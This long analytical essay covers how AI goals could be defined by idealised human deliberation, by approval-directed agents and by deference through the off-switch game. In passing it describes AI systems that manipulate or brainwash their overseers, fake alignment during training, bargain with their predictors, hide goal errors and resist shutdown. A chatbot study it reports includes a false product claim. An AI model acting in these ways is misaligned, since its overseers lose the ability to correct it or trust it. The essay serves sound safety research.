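Nobody ever runs the program. The AI only has to estimate what it would output, and to act well while it is unsure. Suppose the AI looks after a valley and thinks there is a 60% chance that the simulated Marta would want it kept wild for good, and a 40% chance that she would want a city there. The right choice would get a mark of 1 and the wrong one 0. If the AI could leave the valley alone until it had better evidence, and the delay would cost 0.1, then

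- keeping the valley wild for good has an expected mark of 0.6,
- building the city has an expected mark of 0.4,
- waiting has an expected mark of 0.9.

So the AI should wait, for the same reason that Marta keeps both job offers open. It would have reason to act at once only if it were more than 90% sure of her verdict. It could rule out poisoning the valley's inhabitants immediately, because hardly any plausible deliberation would favour that.

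Even with a perfect definition of U, developers would need a way to make an AI pursue this goal. They train current AI systems by rewarding behaviour, and a system could learn to behave well in training without adopting the goal they intended.

### Choices hidden in the model

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the definition turns moral questions into technical ones that nobody knows how to answer. For example, the modellers must decide whether the simulated person gets hungry. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out. But being able to suffer from hunger is part of why people sympathise with those who have no food. The modellers must also decide whose brain to use, at what age to copy it, and how long to let it think, and any of these choices could change the result.

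A simulated Marta could correct some of the modellers' choices. If she suspected that never being hungry had made her callous, she could run a copy of herself that missed meals. But she would first have to notice the problem, using the mind the modellers gave her. The essay also considers a more optimistic reply, that the right values might be so clear that almost anyone would find them given enough time. It concludes that this is possible but too uncertain to stake the future on, which seems right because there is little evidence that different deliberations converge.

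A small error in the verdict could also have large effects. Suppose the AI can bring about a thousand worlds, and the simulated Marta would mark 999 of them correctly but give the highest mark to a terrible one. Picking at random would give a one in a thousand chance of getting the terrible world, but an AI that picks the highest-marked world is certain to choose it. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a usually accurate measure can become misleading once someone optimises for it.

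### A computation too remote to reason about

An AI might be very good at making money or designing weapons and still be unable to make a useful prediction of what a simulated person would conclude after a thousand years with an unlimited computer. It would then be dangerous, but its goal would give it little guidance.

One reply is that the AI needs only rough conclusions. Whatever the simulated Marta eventually valued, she would probably want people to be alive and the AI to have resources to use on their behalf. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the AI would still have to connect an abstract definition with facts about actual people. Christiano later wrote that an AI capable of gaining power might be unable to reason about his 2012 definition, and he called this a basic concern.

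### People who know that they are simulated

The simulated Marta would soon realise that her life wasn't ordinary, because she would have no job or neighbours and would know that her answer might determine the future of the world. People in that position might become obsessed with an idea, frighten themselves, or develop social pressures that nobody outside would endorse. Christiano later raised a milder version of this worry, that hypothetical people so unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

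The designers could take precautions, such as starting many separate groups and having each review the others' work. The simulated people could also foresee these dangers and guard against them. But on the constitutive reading, the simulated Marta's verdict would be correct even if she went mad while deliberating. So the definition is more plausible as a target for an AI than as an account of what makes things good, and we have to judge it by how likely its verdict is to be right.

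### When the AI's choices affect the verdict

The simulated people have to examine the AI's behaviour at some point for their mark to depend on it. But if they do so before settling on a standard, the AI may be able to influence which standard they choose.

Suppose the people in the hypothetical deliberation are choosing between a demanding standard, on which the AI could score 0.6, and an easy one, on which it could score 1. They use their computer to predict what the AI would do under each. If the AI were disposed to cooperate only under the easy standard, and they predicted this and gave in, it would get a higher score without having to send them a message. As in Newcomb's problem, its choice would affect the outcome because somebody had predicted it, so an AI's decision theory may determine whether it would try this.

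The obvious precaution is for the simulated people not to model the AI until they have settled on their standard. An AI can't bargain with people who don't predict what it will do. But the people might come to have good reasons to model it sooner, such as checking that it wouldn't misinterpret their standard, and they might learn enough to do so safely. The protection therefore depends on their judgement about when they are ready to model the AI, and the designers can't verify that judgement in advance.

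### A chain of slightly later selves

A later version of the idea, in the report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replaces the simulated person with real people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano then worked, published the report in December 2021. It is mainly about how to get an AI to tell people honestly what it knows. In its running example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief could tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seemed to be there. An appendix discusses how researchers could use the AI's answers to define a goal if they had solved this problem for straightforward questions.

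They couldn't just ask the AI how good an action's consequences would be. That isn't a straightforward question, and judging the distant future may require concepts that nobody has yet. But Marta can judge what happens to her over the next 24 hours. The proposal uses such judgements as follows:

1. The AI considers many possible worlds, most of which contain a Marta of tomorrow. Tonight's Marta asks what happened to each of them and picks the one she would most like to delegate to. If one of them missed a meal and another had dinner, she will tend to pick the one who had dinner.
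2. The AI predicts which person the chosen Marta would delegate to in turn. This will usually be a slightly later version of herself, but could be somebody else if she considered that person wiser.
3. The AI repeats this step many times, which produces a long chain of delegates.
4. Tonight's AI takes the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

No delegate has to judge anything far beyond her own experience. Marta can't say tonight what should happen in a thousand years, but she can say whom she trusts to take over tomorrow, and later delegates will have learned more. In the real world, the AI can't be sure what will happen, so each delegate would have to choose between probabilities of different successors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* doesn't settle how to combine their opinions.

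Small errors could accumulate. Suppose each daily step has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting Marta's judgement without her noticing. Her chance of avoiding this is 69% over ten years, but less than 3% over a century. The report replies that people already face this risk, since everyone's hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on a similar series of small changes. The comparison is fair, but the outcome depends heavily on whether people recover from their mistakes. If Marta's judgement, once corrupted, had a one in 1,000 chance of recovering each day, it would be sound about 91% of the time in the long run.

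The AI has to keep people safe, gain influence they can use in many ways, and wait for them to decide what they want. It can do this without predicting a distant delegate's opinions in detail. A hostile AI that wanted power would also have to reason about a long series of successors, the future copies of itself that would use its resources. An equally capable AI should therefore be able to reason about the chain of delegates, as long as it also understands what people mean by being safe. This assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy doesn't much hinder an AI competing for influence, and that people are content for AIs to do little more than the basics in the meantime.

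### Manipulation that nobody notices

Marta may not be able to tell whether someone has manipulated her, even though she can tell whether she has eaten. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer shows a person a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person decides to devote her life to making paperclips. The person would never notice anything wrong, so every delegate in the chain would be satisfied with the next.

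The suggested defence relies on successful manipulation being rare unless someone selects for it. Suppose Marta could have seen any of 100 advertisements and doesn't care which. Suppose also that 99 of the resulting versions of Marta would consider a world of paperclips a waste, and only the one who saw the marketer's advertisement would want it. The AI should then follow the 99, and it doesn't need to understand how the advertisement works to do so.

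This defence can also fail. Suppose people stay sane only if they breathe something close to ordinary air, and the AI considers 100 possible atmospheres, 99 of which would slowly drive Marta mad. Most of the resulting Martas would be mad, and the AI would follow them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* therefore treats the average as a presumption that other considerations can override, such as how closely a situation resembles the one people are adapted to. That is sensible, but someone has to decide which resemblances matter, so the problem of specifying an ideal deliberation remains.

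The AI itself might also manipulate people. Suppose one plan would gain many resources for people, who would then rate their world at 7, and another would gain very little but persuade them to rate it at 10. If the AI relies on these ratings, it will choose the second plan. To prevent this, the report proposes having someone other than a world's inhabitants evaluate it, so that the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please.

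### Dai's questions

Christiano told Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory and alignment, that he wanted the new definition to use people who live in the real world under their AI's protection. Ideally, he said, none of them could tell that the AI was only reasoning about them hypothetically.

Dai doubted that an AI could predict all of these people. The chain might lead to someone in a world the AI considered very unlikely, and an AI can become powerful by predicting only likely futures. Christiano replied that the delegates should closely resemble the people who will actually exist. He was wary of very alien delegates, partly because they would be hard to predict. He also said the AI would reason about distant people abstractly, without predicting any particular thing they said.

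Dai also asked how the AI would get the last delegate's opinion about what to do tonight, since she would be absorbed in her own life. The AI could imagine copying her into a virtual room and explaining the situation, but then, as in the 2012 version, the copy would know that she wasn't in the real world.

Christiano's answer was to ask each person only about her own future, much as if she were giving her AI instructions. Suppose that in thirty years Marta asks her AI to restore a ruined coastline, and it can't, because it gathered too few resources in its early years. That world counts as bad, so the AI tonight chooses a course that leads to a different one. The later Marta only says what she wants, and doesn't know that her answer affects an earlier decision.

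Christiano conceded that a strict version of this probably wouldn't work. The later Marta might become wise enough to see that something in her past was a mistake. If she reported it, the AI would avoid the world that contained her, so she would never exist. If she cared mainly about her own life, she might therefore claim to be satisfied. More generally, if people prefer whichever future seems to be theirs, a bad future won't get a low rating, and the AI loses its reason to prepare for a better one. Christiano said it wasn't clear how to handle this, though he expected many other proposals to have worse versions of the problem.

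Real people are easier to predict than a simulated Marta with an unlimited computer, and less likely to go mad from isolation. But using them also has a disadvantage, because the simulated Marta doesn't live in any of the worlds she marks and so has less reason to protect one of them.

### Leaving decision theory to the deliberation

Even with U defined, the AI needs a way to calculate an action's expected utility, and decision theorists disagree about how to do this. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. In Jeffrey's theory, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. In causal decision theory, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because the money is already in place. If the designers build in the wrong theory, the AI may act badly even though its goal is right.

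In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests leaving this question to the deliberation too, by rating actions directly. For any action *a*,

U′(*a*) = how good she would judge *a* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then chooses the action with the highest expected U′. Suppose it predicts that Marta would rate the action she eventually favoured at 1 and the other at 0, and it assigns a 70% probability to her favouring one box. Taking one box has an expected rating of 0.7 and taking both has 0.3, so the AI takes one box. The designers don't have to settle the dispute between the theories. The change also makes the AI resemble one that chooses actions based on whether a person would approve of them.

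An idealised Marta can rate actions well only if she understands their consequences, which may be very complicated. Arbital replies that she only needs to be as wise as the AI. If she would favour an action because of a consequence the AI can't foresee, her opinion can't guide the AI's choice anyway. And anyone we trust with the whole future should be able to work out what an action today would lead to.

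But the designers can't leave everything to the deliberation. The AI needs probabilities for what Marta would conclude before it can calculate an expected rating, so it must already have some way of forming beliefs. Christiano acknowledges that in practice it will also have to predict the results of actions, whatever the right theory is. He is more concerned that a very capable AI might not work by rating each possible action and picking the best. It may have to decide what to think about, and its designers may find it useful to organise the whole system around maximising U. It is then unclear whether U′ could replace U. Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory now, though he isn't convinced that people need to solve it before building such an AI.

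### Letting AIs do the reflecting

All these proposals make the AI follow a human verdict, even if no human ever reaches it. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), an essay by a pseudonymous blogger written for the research organisation Forethought, instead argues for relying on the AIs' own reflection. It proposes that people eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments.

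Part of the case is that AIs could become wiser and kinder than people, and that some decisions will come too quickly for people to make. The essay also argues that moral mistakes could waste almost all of the future's value. For example, totalists think the best population is the one with the greatest total welfare, while critical-level theorists think an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. A world full of lives just below the threshold might be the best possible world to a totalist and worse than an empty one to a critical-level theorist. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would find the right answer, or act on it if an AI told them, since people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it.

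The essay's guess is that a world run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world guided by no moral view would have less than a tenth of that. If both guesses are right, keeping people in charge could lose more than 99% of the possible value. But the guesses depend on the moral theories in dispute, and the essay offers little evidence for the numbers.

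Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand over decisions to AIs only after strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, and after the AIs have shown stable preferences, great intelligence, philosophical skill and good judgement in less important roles, such as running a company. The essay suggests testing their philosophical skill by asking professional philosophers and by designing benchmarks. This seems to be the weakest part of the plan, because the essay also expects the right moral views to look bizarre. If philosophers admired nine of an AI's answers and found a tenth absurd, they might be unable to tell whether the tenth was a discovery or an error.

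The essay rejects leaving people in charge with AIs as advisers. It compares this arrangement to giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. But the amateur can see that Carlsen wins, whereas no comparable result would show people that an AI had the right theory of population.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that we have reason to do what we would want after further reflection, in reply to people who might not care about an AI's moral discoveries. If you would refuse a drink once you learned it was poisoned, you have reason to refuse it now. The argument works for poison, but it is much less convincing when reflection would change what you care about. The essay also proposes a compromise in which people would keep control of the solar system and AIs would decide what happens in the rest of the universe. That would limit what people lose if they dislike the AIs' conclusions,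 but those conclusions would still determine most of the future.

If there are no moral truths to discover, the essay proposes that the AIs carry out a compromise between the views people would hold after ideal reflection. Suppose half of people would become totalists, 30% would come to think there is no moral reason to create extra happy people, and 20% would become critical-level theorists. The AIs should then do what a parliament with seats in those proportions would do. They would therefore have to predict the result of a hypothetical human deliberation, and somebody would have to say which deliberation counts. So the proposal avoids the difficulties of the earlier proposals only if there are moral truths that don't depend on what people would conclude.

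Bentham's Bulldog approvingly quotes a similar arrangement that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Anthropic hopes Claude will follow the true, universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow the consensus that would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways that people endorsed, which is close to Yudkowsky's proposal. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow the ideals in Anthropic's document, as people committed to them would refine them through reflection. Claude would therefore need a view about whether a universal ethics exists before it could tell whether human deliberation should guide it.

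## Choosing each action by the verdict a person would reach

An AI that rates actions instead of whole futures can make do with a more modest deliberation than the proposals above. Christiano describes such an AI in *Approval directed agents*. Whenever it has to act, it follows two steps:

1. For each available action, it estimates the rating a particular person would give that action if she considered it at length.
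2. It takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Christiano calls this person the *overseer*. Suppose Marta is the overseer and her AI is dealing with an invitation. It expects that after some thought she would rate accepting at 0.3, declining at 0.5 and asking her first at 0.9, so it asks her. This procedure applies predicted deferral to everything the AI does. Because the AI predicts the ratings instead of having Marta produce them, she could oversee a hundred such AIs and still spend the day teaching.

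### What the AI gets from its overseer

The AI takes an action only if it expects Marta to think well of it, so her judgement limits what the AI can achieve. In chess, for example, it will pass over a winning move if she would never see why the move works.

Christiano gives several reasons why this limit may matter less than it seems. Because the rating is hypothetical, Marta can have far more time than any real decision would justify, along with assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. She can also judge smaller steps. In chess, she might rate which line of play to examine next instead of which move to make, and a system guided by billions of such judgements could play much better than she does. The AI could also help define a better overseer for its successor. Marta would have to recognise the new overseer as an improvement, which is easier if it has a better memory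 than if it has different tastes.

The main advantage Christiano claims is that mistakes do less damage. An AI with the wrong goal has a reason to keep that goal and hide the error. An approval-directed AI would correct its own design, or even replace its overseer, if it expected the present overseer to approve. If Marta were apathetic and rated carelessly, the AI would do careless work, and she would soon notice.

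Apathy is a favourable example, though, because it doesn't make any harmful action look especially good. If one harmful action looked excellent to Marta, an AI that compared enough actions would find it, just as an AI that picks the highest-marked of a thousand worlds finds the one she marked wrongly. Christiano's remedy is to choose the AI's internal steps by approval too. Marta wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool her, so the AI wouldn't carry one out. Christiano thinks the most important open question is probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent AI that works like this throughout, with no goal-directed parts.

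### The bridge

Ratings can also mislead the AI even when Marta makes no mistakes. In Christiano's example, an AI is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it knows that its overseer would find out for certain whether it will. The overseer would then rate the best action 1 and the other 0.

| Action and way of rating | Bridge holds (99%) | Bridge collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
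|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, best action gets 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Stay, best action gets 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Cross, graded by utility | 1 | −1000 | −9.01 |
| Stay, graded by utility | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first kind of rating, the AI crosses, because crossing is very probably the best action. With graded ratings it stays, because crossing averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1000 = −9.01. Rescaling the ratings doesn't change this. If they run from 0 to 1, a collapse gets 0, staying gets about 0.999 and crossing safely gets 1. Crossing then averages 0.99, which is still less than the rating for staying. The AI should cross only if the chance of a collapse is below 1 in 1,001.

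Christiano's other solution is for Marta to give the top rating to whichever action was best given what the AI knew. Staying then gets 1 whether or not the bridge would have held. But she has to know what the AI knew, which may be difficult if it reasons in ways she can't follow. He recommends using both.

If the AI could phone Marta, it would need only her choice, "cross" or "stay". If it has to predict her verdict and is unsure, it also needs to know how much better one option would be than the other. The same is true of Marta's sister. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that Marta would settle on the publisher and consider it better by 1, and a 30% chance that she would settle on the school and consider it better by 5. The publisher is the likelier verdict, but signing with the publisher is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 compared with signing with the school, so her sister should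 advise the school. In the earlier examples the wrong job was worse by 5 in both states, so the accuracy of the forecast was enough.

The AI also has to know these amounts to decide whether to phone. If a call reduces the value by 0.1, phoning and then doing as Marta says is worth 0.99 − 0.1 = 0.89, which is more than staying or crossing. Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Marta should sometimes give the top rating to consulting her even if the AI has predicted her correctly. The AI will then also consult her when it wrongly believes it knows what she wants.

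Graded ratings raise a further problem when deliberation could change what Marta cares about. The AI averages over possible verdicts, so the ratings need a common scale. One possible Marta comes to love publishing and another comes to love teaching, and each might rate her own favourite at 1 and the other job at 0. Those numbers don't show which of them would lose more by getting the wrong job. Actual deferral avoids this comparison because only one of these Martas comes to exist.

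### A few hours or a very long time

"At length" could mean an afternoon or a thousand years. Christiano warns that thinking for a very long time could change a person's priorities or convince her that she was living in a simulation. He is more comfortable relying on what she would say after a few hours at her desk under normal conditions, which is easier to predict and gives her values less time to change.

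A shorter deliberation usually produces a worse verdict, but that verdict can still be the better one for an AI to predict. Suppose Marta's two jobs are worth 5 each tonight, as before, and the AI's errors in predicting her verdict are unrelated to her own errors.

| Deliberation | Verdict is right | AI forecasts the verdict | AI picks the right job | Worth of following the forecast | Worth of waiting for the verdict |
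|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few hours | 70% | 90% | 66% | 5.80 | 6.00 |
| A very long time | 95% | 60% | 59% | 5.45 | 7.25 |

With these invented figures, Marta should prefer the long deliberation if she can actually carry it out, and the short one if the AI has to guess the outcome.

A longer deliberation is sometimes easier to predict than a shorter one. Suppose Marta is working out whether she could afford the rent in the other city. She might make a mistake in the first hour but would get the sum right after a week of checking, so an AI that can do the sum would predict her answer after a week more reliably than her answer after an hour. Extra time makes prediction harder mainly when it could change what she wants or lead her to ideas the AI can't anticipate. The difficulty also depends on what she is thinking about, since she could spend a month considering which email the AI should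 send next without forming any view about the next century.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the time horizon explicit. It proposes judging a course of events by whether the person, given her preferences at a later time T, would still endorse it or would prefer a readily available revision. Somebody has to choose T, and the choice can change the result, because a move to the publisher might pass the test after a month and fail it after five years.

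Knowing how things turned out may help more than extra time to think. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with a larger language model playing the customers. Some chatbots learned from ratings customers gave right after the conversation, and others from ratings given after customers saw a simulation of how their purchase had worked out. The researchers scored each outcome at −1 if the purchase lacked something the customer needed, 0 if she bought nothing, and up to 1 if she got a suitable item cheaply.

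With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customers' true scores fell below zero. One chatbot falsely claimed that televisions had the resolution a customer wanted. With ratings given in hindsight, satisfaction and true scores rose together. Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight ratings work even if the AI's own model supplies the simulated outcomes, as long as what the chatbot tells the customer can't affect those outcomes. Marta's rating after a simulated year at the publisher might therefore be more useful than her rating after another month at her desk, if the simulation was good.

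### Specifying "at length"

Dai objects that an approval-directed AI must still learn, or its designers must specify, what it means for Marta to consider something at length. It also needs a model of her as she is now, from which the deliberation can start. "A few hours at her desk" specifies how long she thinks and where, but not what she may read or whether she may ring her sister. Dai therefore finds it far from obvious that this approach is much more robust than one in which the AI starts out uncertain about what people want and relies on models of how they act and make mistakes.

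The argument that mistakes here only make the AI less useful is convincing for small mistakes about an ordinary afternoon. If the AI predicts what Marta would say after ten minutes of thought instead of three hours, it will act as a hasty Marta would like, which is unlikely to be a disaster. The argument is less convincing if the AI has learned a version of "at length" in which a skilled persuader sits beside her.

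How the designers specify the deliberation depends on what kind of AI they have, and Christiano considers three kinds. If the AI can put a probability on any sentence, they can ask it what Marta would answer if she understood the situation and had a few hours. If it handles only mathematics, they need something like his 2012 formalisation. If it can only learn from examples, they have to supply ratings and hope that it generalises correctly. He would not want to rely on this last method when the stakes were high.

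### Putting the present overseer inside the AI

Christiano hoped to build such AIs by *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA). A person works with copies of an AI to make better judgements than she could alone, developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that IDA would work well, but tries to keep the idea of approval without relying on IDA in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026).

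He starts from an argument by another researcher, Abram Demski. An AI that tries to get a high output from its utility function will edit the function. Designers can prevent this by having the AI evaluate plans with its current function, which gives a low score to a plan to edit it. Similarly, an AI that tries to get a high rating from Marta may brainwash her. If the AI instead evaluates plans by what Marta would say now, the plan to brainwash her scores badly, because she doesn't want to be brainwashed.

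Byrnes takes two difficulties from Demski. The first is that nobody could inspect the billions of plans an AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for the person, which may judge plans differently than she would. The second is that the person's knowledge limits the AI more tightly once her judgement is part of its thinking. For example, her present self can't evaluate a plan for a new technology if it relies on concepts she doesn't know.

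Byrnes uses human pride to show that the arrangement can exist in an intelligent mind. Alex admires someone who prizes honesty and wants that person's approval. He could get it by pretending to be honest. But the admired person he imagines while making his plans is appalled by the pretence, so Alex is inclined to drop it, even though the real person would never find out. It is less clear what keeps the imagined person accurate. A commenter on the post objected that if imagined approval departs from what is actually good, no feedback will correct it. Byrnes says he has no plan for building a safe AI this way and offers the example only as something to learn from.

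This design also relies on Marta's judgement tonight, and she wants D because she doesn't trust that judgement. It would give her the benefit of a month's thought only if she approved tonight of a plan to obtain it. She might well approve, since she already prefers D to both jobs, but she would then need either a forecast of what she would conclude or the month itself.

### How well models predict considered judgements

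A learned substitute for Marta has to predict what she would think after reflection, which may differ from her first answer. Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, connects this task to an agent that takes the action with the highest approval after slow judgement. Slow judgements are expensive to collect, so Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict them using quick ones in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They collected about 25,000 judgements from more than 800 people on questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. People had 15 seconds for a first estimate, another 60 to revise it and another 180 after that. For political claims they had longer and could search the web.

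The data turned out to be a poor test because the slow judgements were more accurate than the quick ones by less than expected, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. Language models have since come close to Christiano's first case, in which designers simply ask the AI what someone would say. Researchers have tested these models on harder material.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports the most encouraging result. Each of its 30 participants discussed examples of an AI's behaviour with a language model, which guessed what the person's judgements depended on and suggested other features to consider. Twenty-one people judged whether an agent picking apples was respectful, and nine judged what a self-driving car should do in a dilemma. Each then labelled 50 new cases. A model given the record of this dialogue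 predicted the labels 9–12% more accurately than one given only examples with explanations. Knowing how a person reasons therefore seems to help predict their judgements. But the participants labelled the cases soon after the dialogue, so the dialogue may have shaped their judgements as well as revealed them.

Predicting whether an argument will change someone's mind is much harder. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one successful and one not, and had eight language models play the person who wrote the post. The models were wrong in 41–46% of cases, while random guessing would be wrong in 50%. Some accepted too many arguments and others too few. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new material,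 whereas the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Some of these apparent errors may not be real, since a poster may never have read the unsuccessful reply. But the models agreed with one another considerably more than with the people, which suggests that they make the same mistakes about how people are persuaded.

Deliberative polls offer a more direct comparison of first and considered answers. Organisers survey a representative group, give its members time and resources to consider an issue, and survey them again (*DeliberationBench*, 2026). In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used a 2019 poll of 526 American voters. They gave language models the voters' demographic profiles and asked the same questions before and after a balanced briefing on policy. The table gives the average change in hostility towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to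 10.

| Respondents | Change after the briefing |
|---|---|
| The voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

One model moved in the wrong direction, three moved five to seven times too far, and one hardly moved. The voters had also talked in groups and questioned experts, so the models didn't receive quite the same treatment. But when Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both became less hostile by 0.75, which the difference in treatment can't explain. Their answers can shift a good deal without any relevant information.

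Newer models have similar trouble. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including two from the GPT-6 family, on a 2017 South Korean poll about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Each model simulated 498 citizens based on real participants' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors went from 57.0% at the start to 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Depending on the model, support among the simulated citizens started between 29% and 89%, and ended between 31% and 49% after they read summaries and debated. A forecast of no change would have missed the real final figure by about 2 points, while the closest model missed it by 10.

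The debate also had little effect on the simulated citizens' final positions. When Jang and colleagues had them think without seeing what anyone else said, the final figures differed by at most 9 points. In a separate set of debates on environmental and family policy, about half of the simulated citizens changed sides, but far fewer did so when a single line reminded them of their starting position. This may explain why *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports instead that simulated group members rarely gave up a position they had stated. How often simulated people change their minds seems to depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation.

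*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found the same problem outside politics. It used records of 500 group discussions of a logic puzzle, with each person's answer before and after. The puzzle has a correct solution, but the simulated groups still agreed more than the real ones.

People are also hard to predict because their answers vary. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues found prediction error rates 5–16% higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were unstable than for people who were stable in both. They also ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither. A more accurate model can't settle that, because someone must first decide which preference it should predict.

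Suppose a month's thought would lead Marta to the better job four times in five, and an AI forecast her verdict correctly about 59% of the time, as the best model did for the forum posters. It would pick the better job 55% of the time. Following it would be worth about 5.3, compared with 5 for signing tonight and 6.5 for waiting. But the forum models had only one post by a stranger to go on, and the simulated citizens had only a few facts about each person. An AI that had worked with Marta for years might come closer to the 5.9 that her sister's forecast was worth. Marta could check by having it record its forecasts of decisions she was about to think over anyway, then comparing them with what she decided.

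## Whether an AI would go on deferring

An AI gains less by waiting for Marta's verdicts as it gets better at forecasting them. If it ever acted without waiting, she would need to be able to stop it. Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so almost any goal gives an AI some reason to resist.

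### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when an AI would leave its off switch alone. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. It wants what is best for her but doesn't know U. It can

- act at once, which is worth U,
- switch itself off, which is worth 0,
- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

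Suppose she knows U and allows the action whenever it isn't negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. Its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }.

The left-hand amount is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the right-hand amount is the harm it would risk by acting at once. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the person's choice as the free evidence.

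Neth works through an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

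If Rob's range runs from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but it would book without asking if interrupting Alice reduced the value of asking by more than 0.5.

The result also depends on Alice's answer reflecting what the booking is worth to her. If the off switch worked at random, Rob would gain nothing by waiting. When Rob is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if Alice is sure to choose correctly.

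### Misread answers

Suppose Rob misreads Alice's answer with probability *e*, taking yes for no or no for yes. With the range from −10 to 90, there is a 90% chance that she wants the hotel, which Rob then books with probability 1 − *e*. There is a 10% chance that she doesn't want it, and Rob then books it with probability *e*. So asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*.

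| Rob's range | Booking at once | Asking | Asking pays if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26*e* | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41*e* | 1.2% |

Rob benefits from asking when it is unsure, even if it misreads a quarter of the answers. But misreading about one answer in eighty is enough to make it stop asking when it is confident.

Neth gets the same 1.2% by putting the error on Alice's side. Her answer might fail to reflect her preferences because the line is noisy, because she is lying, or because she is deceiving herself. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but engineers can improve a noisy line, while they can't do much about self-deception. However rare such errors are, Rob will stop asking if it is confident enough.

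At an error rate of 2%, asking Alice and then obeying her is worth 39.7, slightly less than booking at once. As when Marta was 90% sure about the publisher, hearing the answer would do no harm if Rob were free to ignore it, but Rob would then book no matter what Alice said.

If Rob's range is accurate, Alice does better on average when Rob doesn't ask. Neth accepts this but points out that the off-switch game was meant to protect people whose AI has the wrong idea of what they want. That protection works only if the AI starts with reasonable probabilities, which may be as hard to specify as the goal. This objection is convincing, especially for irreversible actions. Neth borrows Russell's example of one, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Designers could try to make Rob believe that people never give misleading answers, but Rob would then be bad at any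 task that requires understanding people.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. She allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive an exact threshold for this case. If the AI's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it does best to wait when

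|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*).

With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the AI defers to anyone whose *β* is at most 20. Such a person might allow an action worth 20 as little as 73% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 10, the AI defers only if her *β* is at most 5, which means she allows that action at least 98% of the time. An AI that learns more about someone therefore requires her to be more reliable before it defers. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

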